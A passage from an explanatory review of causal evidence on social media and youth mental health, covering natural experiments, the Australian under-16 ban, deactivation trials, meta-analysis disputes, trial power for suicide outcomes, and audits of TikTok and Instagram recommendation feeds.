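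Facebook admitted more selective colleges earlier, and their students already had worse mental health. The method removes differences between colleges that stay constant over time, and the researchers found no sign that mental health at early and late colleges was already diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey, where a final-year student might have had Facebook for three semesters and a first-year for one. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health, which is harder to explain by differences between colleges.

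Another possibility is that Facebook made students more willing to admit to mental illness. If so, they should have left fewer of the survey's mental health questions blank, and perhaps reported other stigmatized behavior, such as illegal drug use, more often, but the researchers found neither change.

Because the study compared whole colleges, its estimate includes any effect on students who stayed off Facebook while their friends joined. Testing Haidt's argument that social media harms entire cohorts requires this kind of comparison. The effect on severe depression, 0.07σ, was close to the 0.09σ in a trial that paid individuals to leave Facebook for a month, which suggests that most of the harm came from people's own use. But the colleges and the trial differed in so many ways that the match could be a coincidence.

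Braghieri and colleagues also estimated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among American students between 2000 and 2019. This assumes that students in 2019 used Facebook about as much as those in 2005, that it affected both groups equally, and that its effects do not build up over time. The study found that longer exposure was worse, which casts doubt on the last assumption.

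The researchers think Facebook did harm mainly by encouraging students to compare themselves with others. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus and those with credit card debt, who might have felt they were missing out. Facebook's arrival also led students to believe that their peers drank more, although students' own reported drinking hardly changed. This evidence is indirect, since students with debts differ from others in other ways besides how they compare themselves with classmates. The researchers found no significant evidence that Facebook harmed students by distracting them.

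Facebook did not yet rank posts in a personalised feed when most of these colleges joined. The study is therefore good evidence that a platform can harm its users, but not that a recommender algorithm can. It suggests that some of the harm occurs without one. The researchers suspect that later changes made the harm worse, because a ranked feed shows users news of other people's lives without their having to look for it. They also acknowledge that a wider audience may have weakened comparisons with close peers, but their data can't test either idea.

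The index included questions about seriously considering and attempting suicide, but none about self-injury without suicidal intent. Depression and anxiety-related conditions appeared most affected.

### Fast internet and hospital records

Hospital records capture more serious harm than questionnaires do, and they don't depend on how people describe their mood. *Lost in the net* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2025) studied the spread of broadband in Italy. Some towns happened to be closer to the equipment telephone companies had installed for voice calls. Distance from the equipment had not mattered before the internet, but it then affected how easily a town could get broadband.

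Broadband increased mental disorders by 0.08 standard deviations among people born between 1985 and 1995, but had no effect on those born between 1974 and 1984. The harm was concentrated among people who had broadband before age 20. Depression, anxiety, drug abuse and personality disorders rose in both sexes, and eating disorders rose among women and girls.

Self-harm and urgent or compulsory hospital admissions also rose. These increases help to rule out the explanation that people with broadband merely learned to recognise their symptoms and seek a diagnosis. Reading about depression online may make someone more likely to see a doctor, but it is unlikely to make them need compulsory admission.

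In *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health*, Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger (2022) used the rollout of optic fibre in Spain between 2007 and 2019 to study the effects of fast internet. They found that it increased hospital diagnoses of mental health problems among girls but not boys. It also increased addictive internet use and reduced the time adolescents spent sleeping, doing homework and seeing family and friends, and girls accounted for these changes too. They also found a significant increase in adolescent suicide, which was larger among girls.

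The Spanish results differed by sex and most of the Italian results did not, perhaps because the teenagers were doing different things online. Many of the Italians in the affected group were teenagers before Instagram launched in 2010, whereas the Spanish study covers the years when it became popular. This would fit the idea that social media is worse for girls. But the studies also covered different technologies and health systems, and two countries are too few to settle the question.

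The parallel trends assumption is harder to defend over twelve years than over two. The financial crisis hit some Spanish provinces much harder than others while companies were laying fibre, and unemployment also affects families' mental health. A study of this kind must separate the effects of fibre from those of everything else that changed differently across provinces. This is especially hard for suicide, because adolescent suicides are rare and a few deaths can change a province's rate substantially.

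These two studies still come closer than any survey to the test that Hill thought decisive, because they show self-harm or suicide rising after access changed. But the exposure was the internet as a whole. The Spanish researchers, in an article for VoxEU, linked fibre to the period's rapid growth in new media, including Netflix and HBO as well as Instagram and TikTok. Fibre also makes it easier to play games all night or search for information about suicide.

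The Italian researchers found the same pattern with 3G mobile internet, which Columbia Business School takes as a sign that the problem is fast, constantly available internet and not one device or platform. A family suing Instagram could use these studies to argue that something online can lead to self-harm, but not to show how much of the increase Instagram caused, let alone how much its ranking of posts caused. Some of the harm may not depend on what people saw. If teenagers lost sleep, any sufficiently absorbing use of the internet could have had a similar effect.

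### Australia's minimum age

Australia's age limit offers the opposite test because it is meant to take platforms away. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

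Children and parents face no penalties, but companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, which the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). eSafety is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for failing to comply.

eSafety also runs the official evaluation, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) sets out the plan. Researchers recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, shortly before the law took effect, and will survey them until late 2027. They will also interview some families, track some children's phones, and link some answers to health and school records. A regulator that evaluates a law it enforces has a stake in the result, but its academic partners have the right to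 publish whatever they find.

The first results, in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), compare the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, before the law and about three months after it:

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
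| Children who said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Many children kept their accounts without having to evade an age check. When asked why they still had one, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Children could give more than one answer, and 37.1% said they had listed their age as 16 or over.

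A separate University of Newcastle study in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found more deliberate evasion. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), 15% to 19% reported using fake accounts, and 9% to 29% used someone else's account. More than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

In the official survey, children's sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing and psychological distress did not change. Most children (65.4%) said the law had not affected them, while 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one.

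The lack of improvement is almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful, because any improvement would probably have been too small for the survey to detect. About 85% of students joined Facebook when it reached their college, so an average effect of 0.085σ implies an effect of about 0.1σ on each user. If that figure applied to Australian children, and a tenth of them gave up social media entirely, average mental health would improve by about 0.01σ. The smallest average change that the survey identified as statistically significant was 0.09σ, about nine times as large. Even the 0.01σ estimate is too high, because use fell by much less than account ownership.

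The law targets accounts, but children can watch some platforms without logging in. A child who does so may get a less personalised feed, so the law might weaken the recommender algorithm's influence on some children without taking them off the platform. The survey did not measure this. Children also turned more often to messaging apps and online games, and the share using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, as Holt reported in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026).

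Even if companies enforce the limit fully, the evaluation will have no comparison group (the second row of the invented table above), because the law applies to all Australian children under 16 at once. Any change could be due to growing up, the time of year or other events. The children did more homework after the law, for instance, but the first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place during the school year.

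To compensate, eSafety plans to compare children who comply with the restrictions and children who don't. But a child who gives up TikTok when told to probably differs in other ways from one who borrows a sister's account, which is the problem natural experiments are supposed to avoid. Teenagers just over 16 are a better comparison group. In the Newcastle study, daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 and rose among those over 16, which suggests that the law had some effect. But older teenagers also differ from younger ones in other ways, and may use social media less if their younger friends leave.

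Measuring self-harm will be harder still. Of 3,036 children eligible to have their health records linked to their answers, only 283 had completed the consent process. If one in 100 of those 283 needed treatment for self-harm in a year, there would be about three cases. eSafety expects about half of the sample to drop out at each survey, leaving between 450 and 560 children by the last one. Children in distress may be the most likely to leave. National hospital records would cover enough children, and eSafety hopes to use anonymous data on the whole population, but researchers would still need a comparison group to interpret a fall in admissions for self-harm.

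Other countries might eventually provide a natural experiment. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have all moved towards similar laws, Xinhua reports. If their limits take effect on different dates, researchers could compare hospital admissions for self-harm in countries with a limit to those in countries still waiting for one, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. They would have few countries to work with, and companies would have to enforce the limits well enough to change what most children do. The comparison would also measure the effect of losing a whole platform, not just its ranking of posts.

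## Trials in which people stop using social media

In a deactivation trial, researchers recruit existing users of a platform and pay a randomly chosen group to stay off it for a few weeks, then compare their mood with that of the others. Those who stay on show what would have happened otherwise, which researchers have to estimate when they study a platform's launch or a law restricting it. Because chance decides who leaves, unhappy people are no more likely to be in one group than the other, which removes confounding and reverse causation at the start. These trials provide the strongest evidence on the second of the three links, from exposure to a worse mental state, but they are far too small to measure effects on self-harm.

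### How a deactivation trial works

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the two largest trials, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, which ran in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on the project with unpaid academics, who had the final say over the analysis. Meta could not block publication.

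Meta showed a random sample of American adults an invitation pinned to the top of their feeds. People who clicked on it said how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts, and only those who would accept $25 a week could continue.

| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Clicked on the invitation | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Agreed to deactivate and enrolled | 43,249 | 42,658 |
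| Entered the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the people Meta invited took part. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the platform's users in race, education, politics and amount of use, but weighting can't correct for other differences between people who took part and people who refused. The trial is missing people who would not give up Instagram for $25 a week, and they may be more attached to the app than those who took part.

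A lottery then offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks, while the other 73% received $25 to stay away for the first week only. Because the control group also left briefly, everyone went through a deactivation and knew the study was about it. This reduced the risk that one group would drop out more often, or try harder to give the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into one index.

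Some people who accepted payment to stay off the platform logged in anyway. During the five weeks when only one group was supposed to be away, 15% to 20% of that group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control group. A simple comparison of the groups therefore understates the effect of leaving, so the researchers divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in use. On Facebook, use was 87% lower in the group paid to stay away, so a raw difference of about 0.052σ becomes 0.060σ.

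Dropouts can bias a randomized trial. If people who felt miserable without Facebook stopped answering surveys, the remaining participants would make quitting look better than it was. About 10% of the Facebook participants and 13% of the Instagram participants missed the final survey, and people paid to stay off for six weeks were about two percentage points more likely to complete it than the controls. Allcott and colleagues recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about this gap. The improvement from leaving Facebook remained, but the effect of leaving Instagram could have been zero or very slightly negative.

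### What happened when people left Facebook and Instagram

Two of the same economists had helped to run an earlier trial, which *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports. Its adverts reached 1.9 million people, of whom 2,897 entered the lottery, and it paid some of them to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being improved by 0.09σ. The estimates from 2020 were smaller. Positive numbers in this table mean that people who left felt better:

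| Outcome | Facebook (σ) | p | Instagram (σ) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | <0.001 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | <0.001 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.156 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.205 |

A lower p-value means a result is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.002 for the Facebook index and 0.139 for Instagram, so only the Facebook result met the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance.

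These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of mood. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials of psychological interventions such as mindfulness, which found an average improvement in well-being of 0.27σ. Happiness changed most and anxiety least, although the public argument is mostly about anxiety and depression. If 10% of people off Facebook pass some threshold for depression and scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.039σ means that 10.7% of people on Facebook would pass it. That is a relative risk of 1.07 and a probability of causation of about 7%.

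The effect may be larger than average in some groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111σ (p = 0.002), more than twice the estimate for any other group of Instagram users. This fits the long-standing concern about young women and Instagram, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences among the four age and sex groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook, by contrast, had larger benefits for people over 35.

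The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, quoted in Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025), objected that researchers can learn little about ordinary life online from the six weeks before a presidential election. The objection is reasonable, since participants' mood did dip around the election. But if political posts caused most of the distress, one would expect the benefits to differ for people who were more involved in politics, and they did not differ significantly. Ferguson also said that the study found "no reliable evidence" that cutting social media time improves mental health. This is defensible for Instagram but hard to reconcile with the Facebook result, which passed the strictest test the researchers had set.

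His point about time is better supported. Some participants let the researchers track their phones. Those who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it and about 20 minutes more on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, so their total phone use did not fall significantly. Those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes. The Instagram trial therefore compares Instagram with other phone use, much of which also involves a recommender algorithm. If all these apps were equally harmful, a trial of this kind would find no effect.

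Allcott and colleagues also used their data to check the methods of the surveys and cohort studies. They estimated the effect of Facebook and Instagram first by comparing heavy with light users and then by following the same people over time. Both methods produced estimates that differed unpredictably from the trial results and sometimes had the wrong sign. The comparison covers only American adults over a few weeks, but it is a reason not to treat a β from a survey as a rough estimate of the causal effect.

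### Trials with teenagers

Everyone in those trials was an adult, and trials with younger people have so far produced little evidence. *Social media detox and youth mental health* (2025) followed 373 people aged 18 to 24 for two weeks and then invited them to take a week off five platforms. Among the 295 who accepted, anxiety fell by 0.44σ and depression by 0.37σ, at least nine times the corresponding effects in the Facebook trial. But the break was not randomly assigned, as psychologists pointed out in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025). Participants chose the break and probably expected it to help, and there was no control group to show whether their mood would have improved that week anyway.

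The British government's *Social media restriction pilots* (DSIT, 2026) describes a month in which 309 families with teenagers aged 13 to 17 tested a 15-minute daily limit on each app, an overnight curfew or the removal of apps altogether. Researchers interviewed the families before and after to learn whether the rules were workable and how they affected daily life, so the study was not designed to estimate an effect on mental health.

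The trial most likely to provide such an estimate is under way in Bradford, in the north of England. According to its entry in a public register of trials, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), it will randomly assign whole year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 in 10 to 12 secondary schools, with at least one restricted and one unrestricted year group in each school. Pupils in the restricted groups install an app that limits their daily social media use and blocks it between 9 pm and 7 am for six weeks. The register gives the daily limit as one hour, but the research programme's own guidance, Born in Bradford's *For partners, policymakers and wider stakeholders*, gives it as two. The main outcome is anxiety, measured by questionnaire. Results are due in spring or summer 2027, according to Lightfoot and Lewer's *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s* (2026).

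Restricting a whole year group at once means that most of a pupil's school friends face the same limits. If Haidt is right that the harm falls on whole groups, a trial that does this should find a larger benefit than one that pays scattered individuals to leave. But its estimates are less precise, because pupils in the same year share teachers, exams and quarrels, and their moods move together. Born in Bradford expects to have 4,000 to 5,000 participants and to be able to detect effects of about 0.15σ. A trial that assigned 4,500 pupils one by one could detect about 0.08σ. Unless restricting whole groups or studying younger people makes the effect much larger than the 0.06σ in the Facebook trial, the Bradford trial could easily miss it, so a finding of "no significant effect" would not mean that social media is harmless.

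Pupils can also override the limits, and they earn tickets to a prize draw for each day they don't. The app runs only on their main phone. It records how long they spend on each platform but not what they see, because pupils worried about privacy. The government has announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which Born in Bradford expects to take effect by spring 2027. Recruitment may run until the end of March, so the ban could apply to the unrestricted groups before the last of them have finished the trial.

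### The dispute over pooled results

Most of these trials are small, so researchers often combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088σ (d = 0.088 in his notation), where a positive number means that social media made people feel worse. The confidence interval ran from −0.018 to 0.197. Because it included zero, Ferguson concluded that the results undermined claims that cutting back would help adolescents. He also wrote on Twitter that reducing social media time "has NO impact on mental health", but later deleted the post.

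An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the effect is zero, and this one also includes every estimate from the large deactivation trials. Haidt and Rausch had a different objection, that Ferguson had averaged experiments that were too different to combine. In some, people were asked to give up social media for weeks, while in others they looked at Facebook or Instagram for ten minutes in a laboratory. Haidt and Rausch argue that heavy users go through withdrawal when they stop, so a break of a few days will make them feel worse before they feel better. They sorted Ferguson's results by the length of the trial and found the largest benefits in the longest trials.

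The statistician Matthew Jané checked their work. In *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024), he noted that they had taken simple averages, which count a trial of 86 people as heavily as one of 1,661, and had given no measure of uncertainty. Using Ferguson's data, he recalculated the averages with proper weights:

| Type of experiment | Number | Simple average (σ) | Weighted average (σ) | 95% interval |
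|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting back for two weeks or more | 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.005 to 0.36 |
| Cutting back for one week | 6 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.41 |
| Cutting back for less than a week | 4 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.44 to 0.10 |
| Brief exposure | 7 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.32 |

The result for the shortest breaks is what withdrawal would produce, but it comes from four experiments and could be chance. After weighting, one week off helped almost as much as several, so the data give little support to the idea that benefits appear only after a few weeks. Jané also criticised Rausch and Haidt for dividing length, a continuous quantity, into bins and for choosing the bins after seeing the data. They have since added weighted averages and confidence intervals to their table.

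Ferguson's data also contained mistakes, which David Stein describes in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. In one experiment, people's mood got worse after they used social media for half an hour, yet Ferguson recorded a benefit of 0.365σ because he compared them with people made to sit alone in a room doing nothing. Replacing that benefit with a harm of 0.27σ moved the average to 0.106σ (interval 0.002 to 0.210). Stein's 0.27σ estimate also has a weakness, because it measures the change in mood within one group and so doesn't use the random assignment. When he also corrected another effect size and three sample sizes, and removed two studies that broke Ferguson's own inclusion rules, the average rose to 0.146σ (interval 0.048 to 0.244). Ferguson acknowledged errors in the sample sizes and promised corrections.

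The choice of outcome made a bigger difference. Ferguson had averaged all the outcomes each study measured, such as loneliness, self-esteem, life satisfaction and depression, into a single number. Stein kept only the 11 trials that measured depression or anxiety, and the average effect rose to 0.26σ (interval 0.13 to 0.40). These numbers still mix in other outcomes, and After Babel concedes that they are weak evidence. Mixing outcomes can change the result considerably. For a 140-person trial of a week without social media, Ferguson's method gave an effect of 0.80σ, while Allcott and colleagues calculated 0.47σ from the trial's measures of well-being.

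*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), a later meta-analysis, looked only at depression. It pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total and found an improvement of 0.25σ (interval 0.10 to 0.41) after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. The midterm trial alone had more participants than that, so the pool cannot include it or the much larger trials of 2020. A trial of average size, about 150 people, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.46σ or larger, and small trials that reach significance tend to overstate the effect.

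Adding the large trials would not settle the matter, because a standard meta-analysis assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial. Each trial's weight is 1/(τ² + v), where τ² measures how much true effects vary and v measures the trial's imprecision. In Jané's calculation τ² is 0.0564. The midterm trial has a v of 0.0024 and a trial of 121 students has a v of 0.0337, so their weights are 17.0 and 11.1. The midterm trial is nearly 14 times as large but counts only about one and a half times as much. This weighting makes sense if each trial studied a different kind of break in a different kind of person, but it is a mistake if the small trials are simply less reliable.

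Both explanations are probably partly true. Several small trials recruited students or distressed young people, who may have more to gain, and some used fuller questionnaires than the three questions in the 2020 trials. But publication bias and participants' expectations also distort results most in small trials. The direction of the effect is now fairly well established for breaks of a week or more, but its size could be anywhere from about 0.05σ to 0.25σ. Ferguson decided in advance that anything below 0.21σ was too small to matter, so much of the remaining disagreement is about that threshold.

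### Expectations, friends and the algorithm

Drug trials give the control group a placebo, but a break from Instagram has no equivalent. Participants know whether they have left, and many have read that leaving will do them good. In the Bradford trial, every pupil installs the app and completes the first survey before learning which group they are in. This limits the problem, but the restrictions then make the group obvious. In the 2020 trials, the questions about mood were part of a long survey about politics, which made their purpose harder to guess and may be one reason for the smaller effects.

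After Babel argues that loneliness may not improve much until some of a person's friends also cut back. If so, a trial of people whose friends stay online would underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving together. Such a trial could also overestimate the benefit, because someone who leaves for six weeks can expect to find their friends there when they return, but could not if the platform closed.

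Trials that last a few weeks may also be too short. If years of use gradually change how a girl sees her body, a month away may not undo it, in which case the trial will underestimate the platform's harm. Meta's own unpublished deactivation study was also short.

None of these trials isolates the effect of the recommender algorithm, because people who deactivate their accounts lose the whole platform. To test the algorithm, researchers have to leave people on the platform and change the order of the posts they see.

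### How many people a trial of suicide attempts would need

Every participant contributes to an average mood score, so a trial needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06σ. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power. For a rare event such as a suicide attempt, most participants contribute nothing but a zero. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

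n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who would have the event off the platform and p₂ the share who would have it on the platform. The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in twenty, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. Suppose that 1.0% of teenagers off a platform would attempt suicide in a year and 1.2% of those on it would. These are illustrative rates, and they imply a relative risk of 1.2. Then:

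n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0119) / 0.000004 ≈ 43,000

For suicide deaths, with a rise from 10 to 12 per 100,000, the same sum gives about 4.3 million.

| Outcome over one year | Off the platform | On the platform | People per group | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts | 1.0% | 1.2% | 43,000 | 430 and 516 |
| Suicide deaths | 10 per 100,000 | 12 per 100,000 | 4.3 million | 430 and 516 |

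The expected numbers of cases are the same in both rows. Chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 31 cases (the square root of 430 + 516). The expected difference of 86 cases is 2.8 times that, which matches the 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula. A trial needs roughly 950 cases in total, so the rarer the event, the more people it has to enroll.

The largest trial so far paid about 5,400 people to stay off Facebook for five weeks longer than the controls. If 1.0% of people attempt suicide each year, about five of the 5,400 would have done so in those five weeks. A six-week trial would need about 370,000 people in each group to detect the same relative risk, even if the benefit of leaving began on the first day.

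Real trials would need more people than the formula gives. If participants broke the rules as often as those in the Facebook trial, the 43,000 would rise to about 57,000. Ethics committees and researchers also exclude the people most at risk. Veeva's *Does social media impact adolescent mental health*, a registry entry, describes a trial of 500 adolescents getting their first smartphone that excludes anyone who has ever had suicidal thoughts. If such a rule halved the rate of attempts, a trial would need twice as many people. At $25 a week, paying 43,000 people to stay off social media for a year would cost about $56 million.

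A platform could run a trial on this scale much more cheaply, because it can change what millions of people see without paying any of them to leave. But it would still need hospital and death records, which platforms don't hold, to find out which of them harmed themselves.

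## Audits of recommendations and experiments that change the feed

Audits and feed experiments test the recommender algorithm more directly than deactivation trials can. In an audit, researchers open accounts and record what the algorithm recommends to them, which tests the first of the three links, from the algorithm to exposure. In a feed experiment, researchers leave people on the platform but change which posts appear, or in what order, and then ask how people feel. Audits have shown that when an account lingers on sad videos, TikTok and Instagram can fill its feed with more of them. Most feed experiments have measured political attitudes, but one that measured anxiety and depression found that hiding hostile posts made people feel worse.

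### How researchers audit a feed

In a typical audit, a researcher creates an account, gives it an age and a country, and follows a fixed rule about which posts to watch. The account has no friends and no history, so any change in its feed should come from the rule, the stated age and country, or chance. Most audits concern TikTok, whose main feed of recommended videos, called For You, depends heavily on how long a user watches each one. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) credits the *Wall Street Journal* with an early demonstration of the effect of watch time, using more than 100 automated accounts in 2021.

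*Deadly by Design* (2022) reports an audit of TikTok by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group's researchers opened eight accounts in four countries, each with a stated age of 13, and recorded the first half hour on each. They liked any video about body image, mental health or eating disorders and watched it for ten seconds, and they scrolled past everything else.

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) used software to run 40 TikTok accounts, set up as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States, for about an hour a day over ten days. Some accounts rewatched videos with terms linked to mental health in their descriptions, while a control group rewatched videos on subjects like comedy and travel. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the end, leaving 31. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher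 ran three French accounts by hand and rewatched anything sad or related to mental health.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, gave the algorithm a much stronger signal. For *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), researchers posing as a 15-year-old girl spent months looking up posts about suicide, self-harm and depression on Instagram and TikTok, then watched several hundred recommended videos in a row.

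Academic audits vary an account's behaviour to see how its recommendations change. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week and collected 8,727 videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that expressed loneliness or depression, and half searched for help. An AI model then judged whether each recommended video was about mental health. A third of the accounts watched such videos for an extra 25 seconds, a third skipped them and lingered on other videos, and a third watched every video for the same few seconds.

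These audits counted different things, so their percentages are not comparable:

| Audit | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Videos about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide in the first 30 minutes | 35 on four ordinary accounts, 109 on four with usernames about losing weight |
| Amnesty International, Kenya and US | Potentially harmful mental health videos | 17% in the first hour, 44% in the tenth |
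| Amnesty International, France | Sad or depressive videos | Up to half the feed within 20 minutes |
| Molly Rose Foundation | Posts about suicide, self-harm or intense despair | 97% of 300 Instagram Reels, 96% of 342 TikTok videos |
| Jamie and colleagues | Videos about mental health of any kind | About 45% for accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for accounts that skipped them |

In the 2022 audit, the shortest time before an account received a post about suicide was 2.6 minutes. Two of the three French accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third within three hours. All three received sad videos in their first five minutes, before they had shown any preference.

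### How much the percentages mean

The control group in Kenya and the United States is the best evidence that the algorithm was responding to the accounts' behaviour. After five or six hours, accounts that showed an interest in mental health were receiving roughly ten times as many potentially harmful videos as the control accounts. If TikTok simply contained many sad videos, both groups would have seen them. Amnesty International acknowledged that it had too few accounts for statistical tests, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

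The 2022 audit has a weaker comparison. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that accounts with usernames about losing weight received 12 times as many self-harm and suicide videos as the other accounts (74 against 6), and concluded that TikTok was targeting vulnerable teenagers. But the same accounts received far fewer videos about body image (17 against 87), although a username about weight should lead to more of them. The difference more likely arose because feeds diverge early by chance. An account that happens to be shown a suicide video in its third minute, and likes it, will be shown more. With four accounts in each group, one or two such feeds could produce most of the difference.

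The Molly Rose Foundation's 97% covers posts of very different kinds. A single Reel could fall into several of its categories:

| Type of recommended Reel | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes or glorifies suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% |
| Refers to suicide methods | 14% | 20% |
| Refers to suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 55% | 44% |
| Expresses intense depression, misery or despair | 99% | 97% |

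Most of the videos therefore counted as harmful because they expressed despair, which the Molly Rose Foundation considers dangerous in large quantities. That may be right, but an audit cannot test the effect of such videos. Other audits also used broad categories. Amnesty's 2023 scheme included videos of people describing their own depression without romanticising it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not separate recovery videos from the rest, because researchers often couldn't tell what the maker intended and because even a well-meant video may distress someone.

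The 2026 academic audit also has a problem with its labels. Jamie and colleagues compared the AI model's judgments with a person's on 100 videos. The model flagged every video about mental health, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about the subject. It flagged 25% of all the videos in the audit. If the error rate was the same throughout, about 16% of the videos were about mental health and 9% were false alarms, so the model wrongly flagged roughly one in nine of the videos on other subjects (9 out of 84).

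An account that received no mental health videos would then appear to receive about 11%, nearly the same share as the accounts that skipped them. The researchers concluded that avoiding the subject reduces exposure without ending it, but the remaining exposure may be mostly mislabelled videos. Their main finding still holds, because the correction only lowers the share for accounts that lingered from 45% to about 38%.

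They also reported that at least 98.5% of sessions of about 40 videos contained a potentially harmful one. If one video in ten were given that label, rightly or wrongly, about 98.5% of sessions would contain one (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). The paper's overall figures for potentially harmful videos are harder to use. For accounts that lingered, they are 22.5% of all videos and 42.4% of recommended ones, but these shares should be nearly equal because all but 14 of the roughly 290 videos each account watched were recommendations.

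### Test accounts and real teenagers

TikTok said the 2022 audit did not reflect how real people behave or what they see, that what people find distressing varies, and that some users want to share their recovery. Meta's representative made a related argument at the inquest into Molly Russell's death, calling the posts she had seen "nuanced and complicated" and saying that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express them.

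The objection about behaviour is partly right, since few teenagers skip every cheerful video for three hours. The Molly Rose Foundation says it did not try to show what a typical child would see. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits reproduced poorly and that their findings soon went out of date, which is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

But automated accounts can also understate what a real user would receive. Amnesty's software watched videos without liking, saving or commenting, so it gave the algorithm fewer clues than an interested teenager would. In the 2023 audit, mental health videos took over feeds in under 21 minutes when researchers ran the accounts by hand, compared with four to five hours when the accounts were automated.

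An audit can also test a safeguard even if it doesn't resemble ordinary use. In its 2024 risk assessment under EU law, TikTok said it had measures to prevent feeds from concentrating on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness. Amnesty International found no sign of these measures in its three French feeds. Three accounts are enough to show that the measures can fail, but far too few to estimate how many children end up in such feeds.

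Researchers have to survey real children to estimate how many see such posts. The Independent's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 young people in which half of the girls had seen posts about subjects like self-harm, suicide or eating disorders in a single week. According to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025), the survey covered six platforms and also asked about posts that made low mood seem normal or appealing. The survey answers the complaint about artificial accounts but not the one about broad categories. Like other surveys, it can't show whether the algorithm delivered the posts.

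### Separating amplification from choice

If a teenager watches sad videos and TikTok then shows more of them, the teenager and the algorithm have both shaped the feed. Amplification is the part that the algorithm adds, and its size depends on what the feed is compared with.

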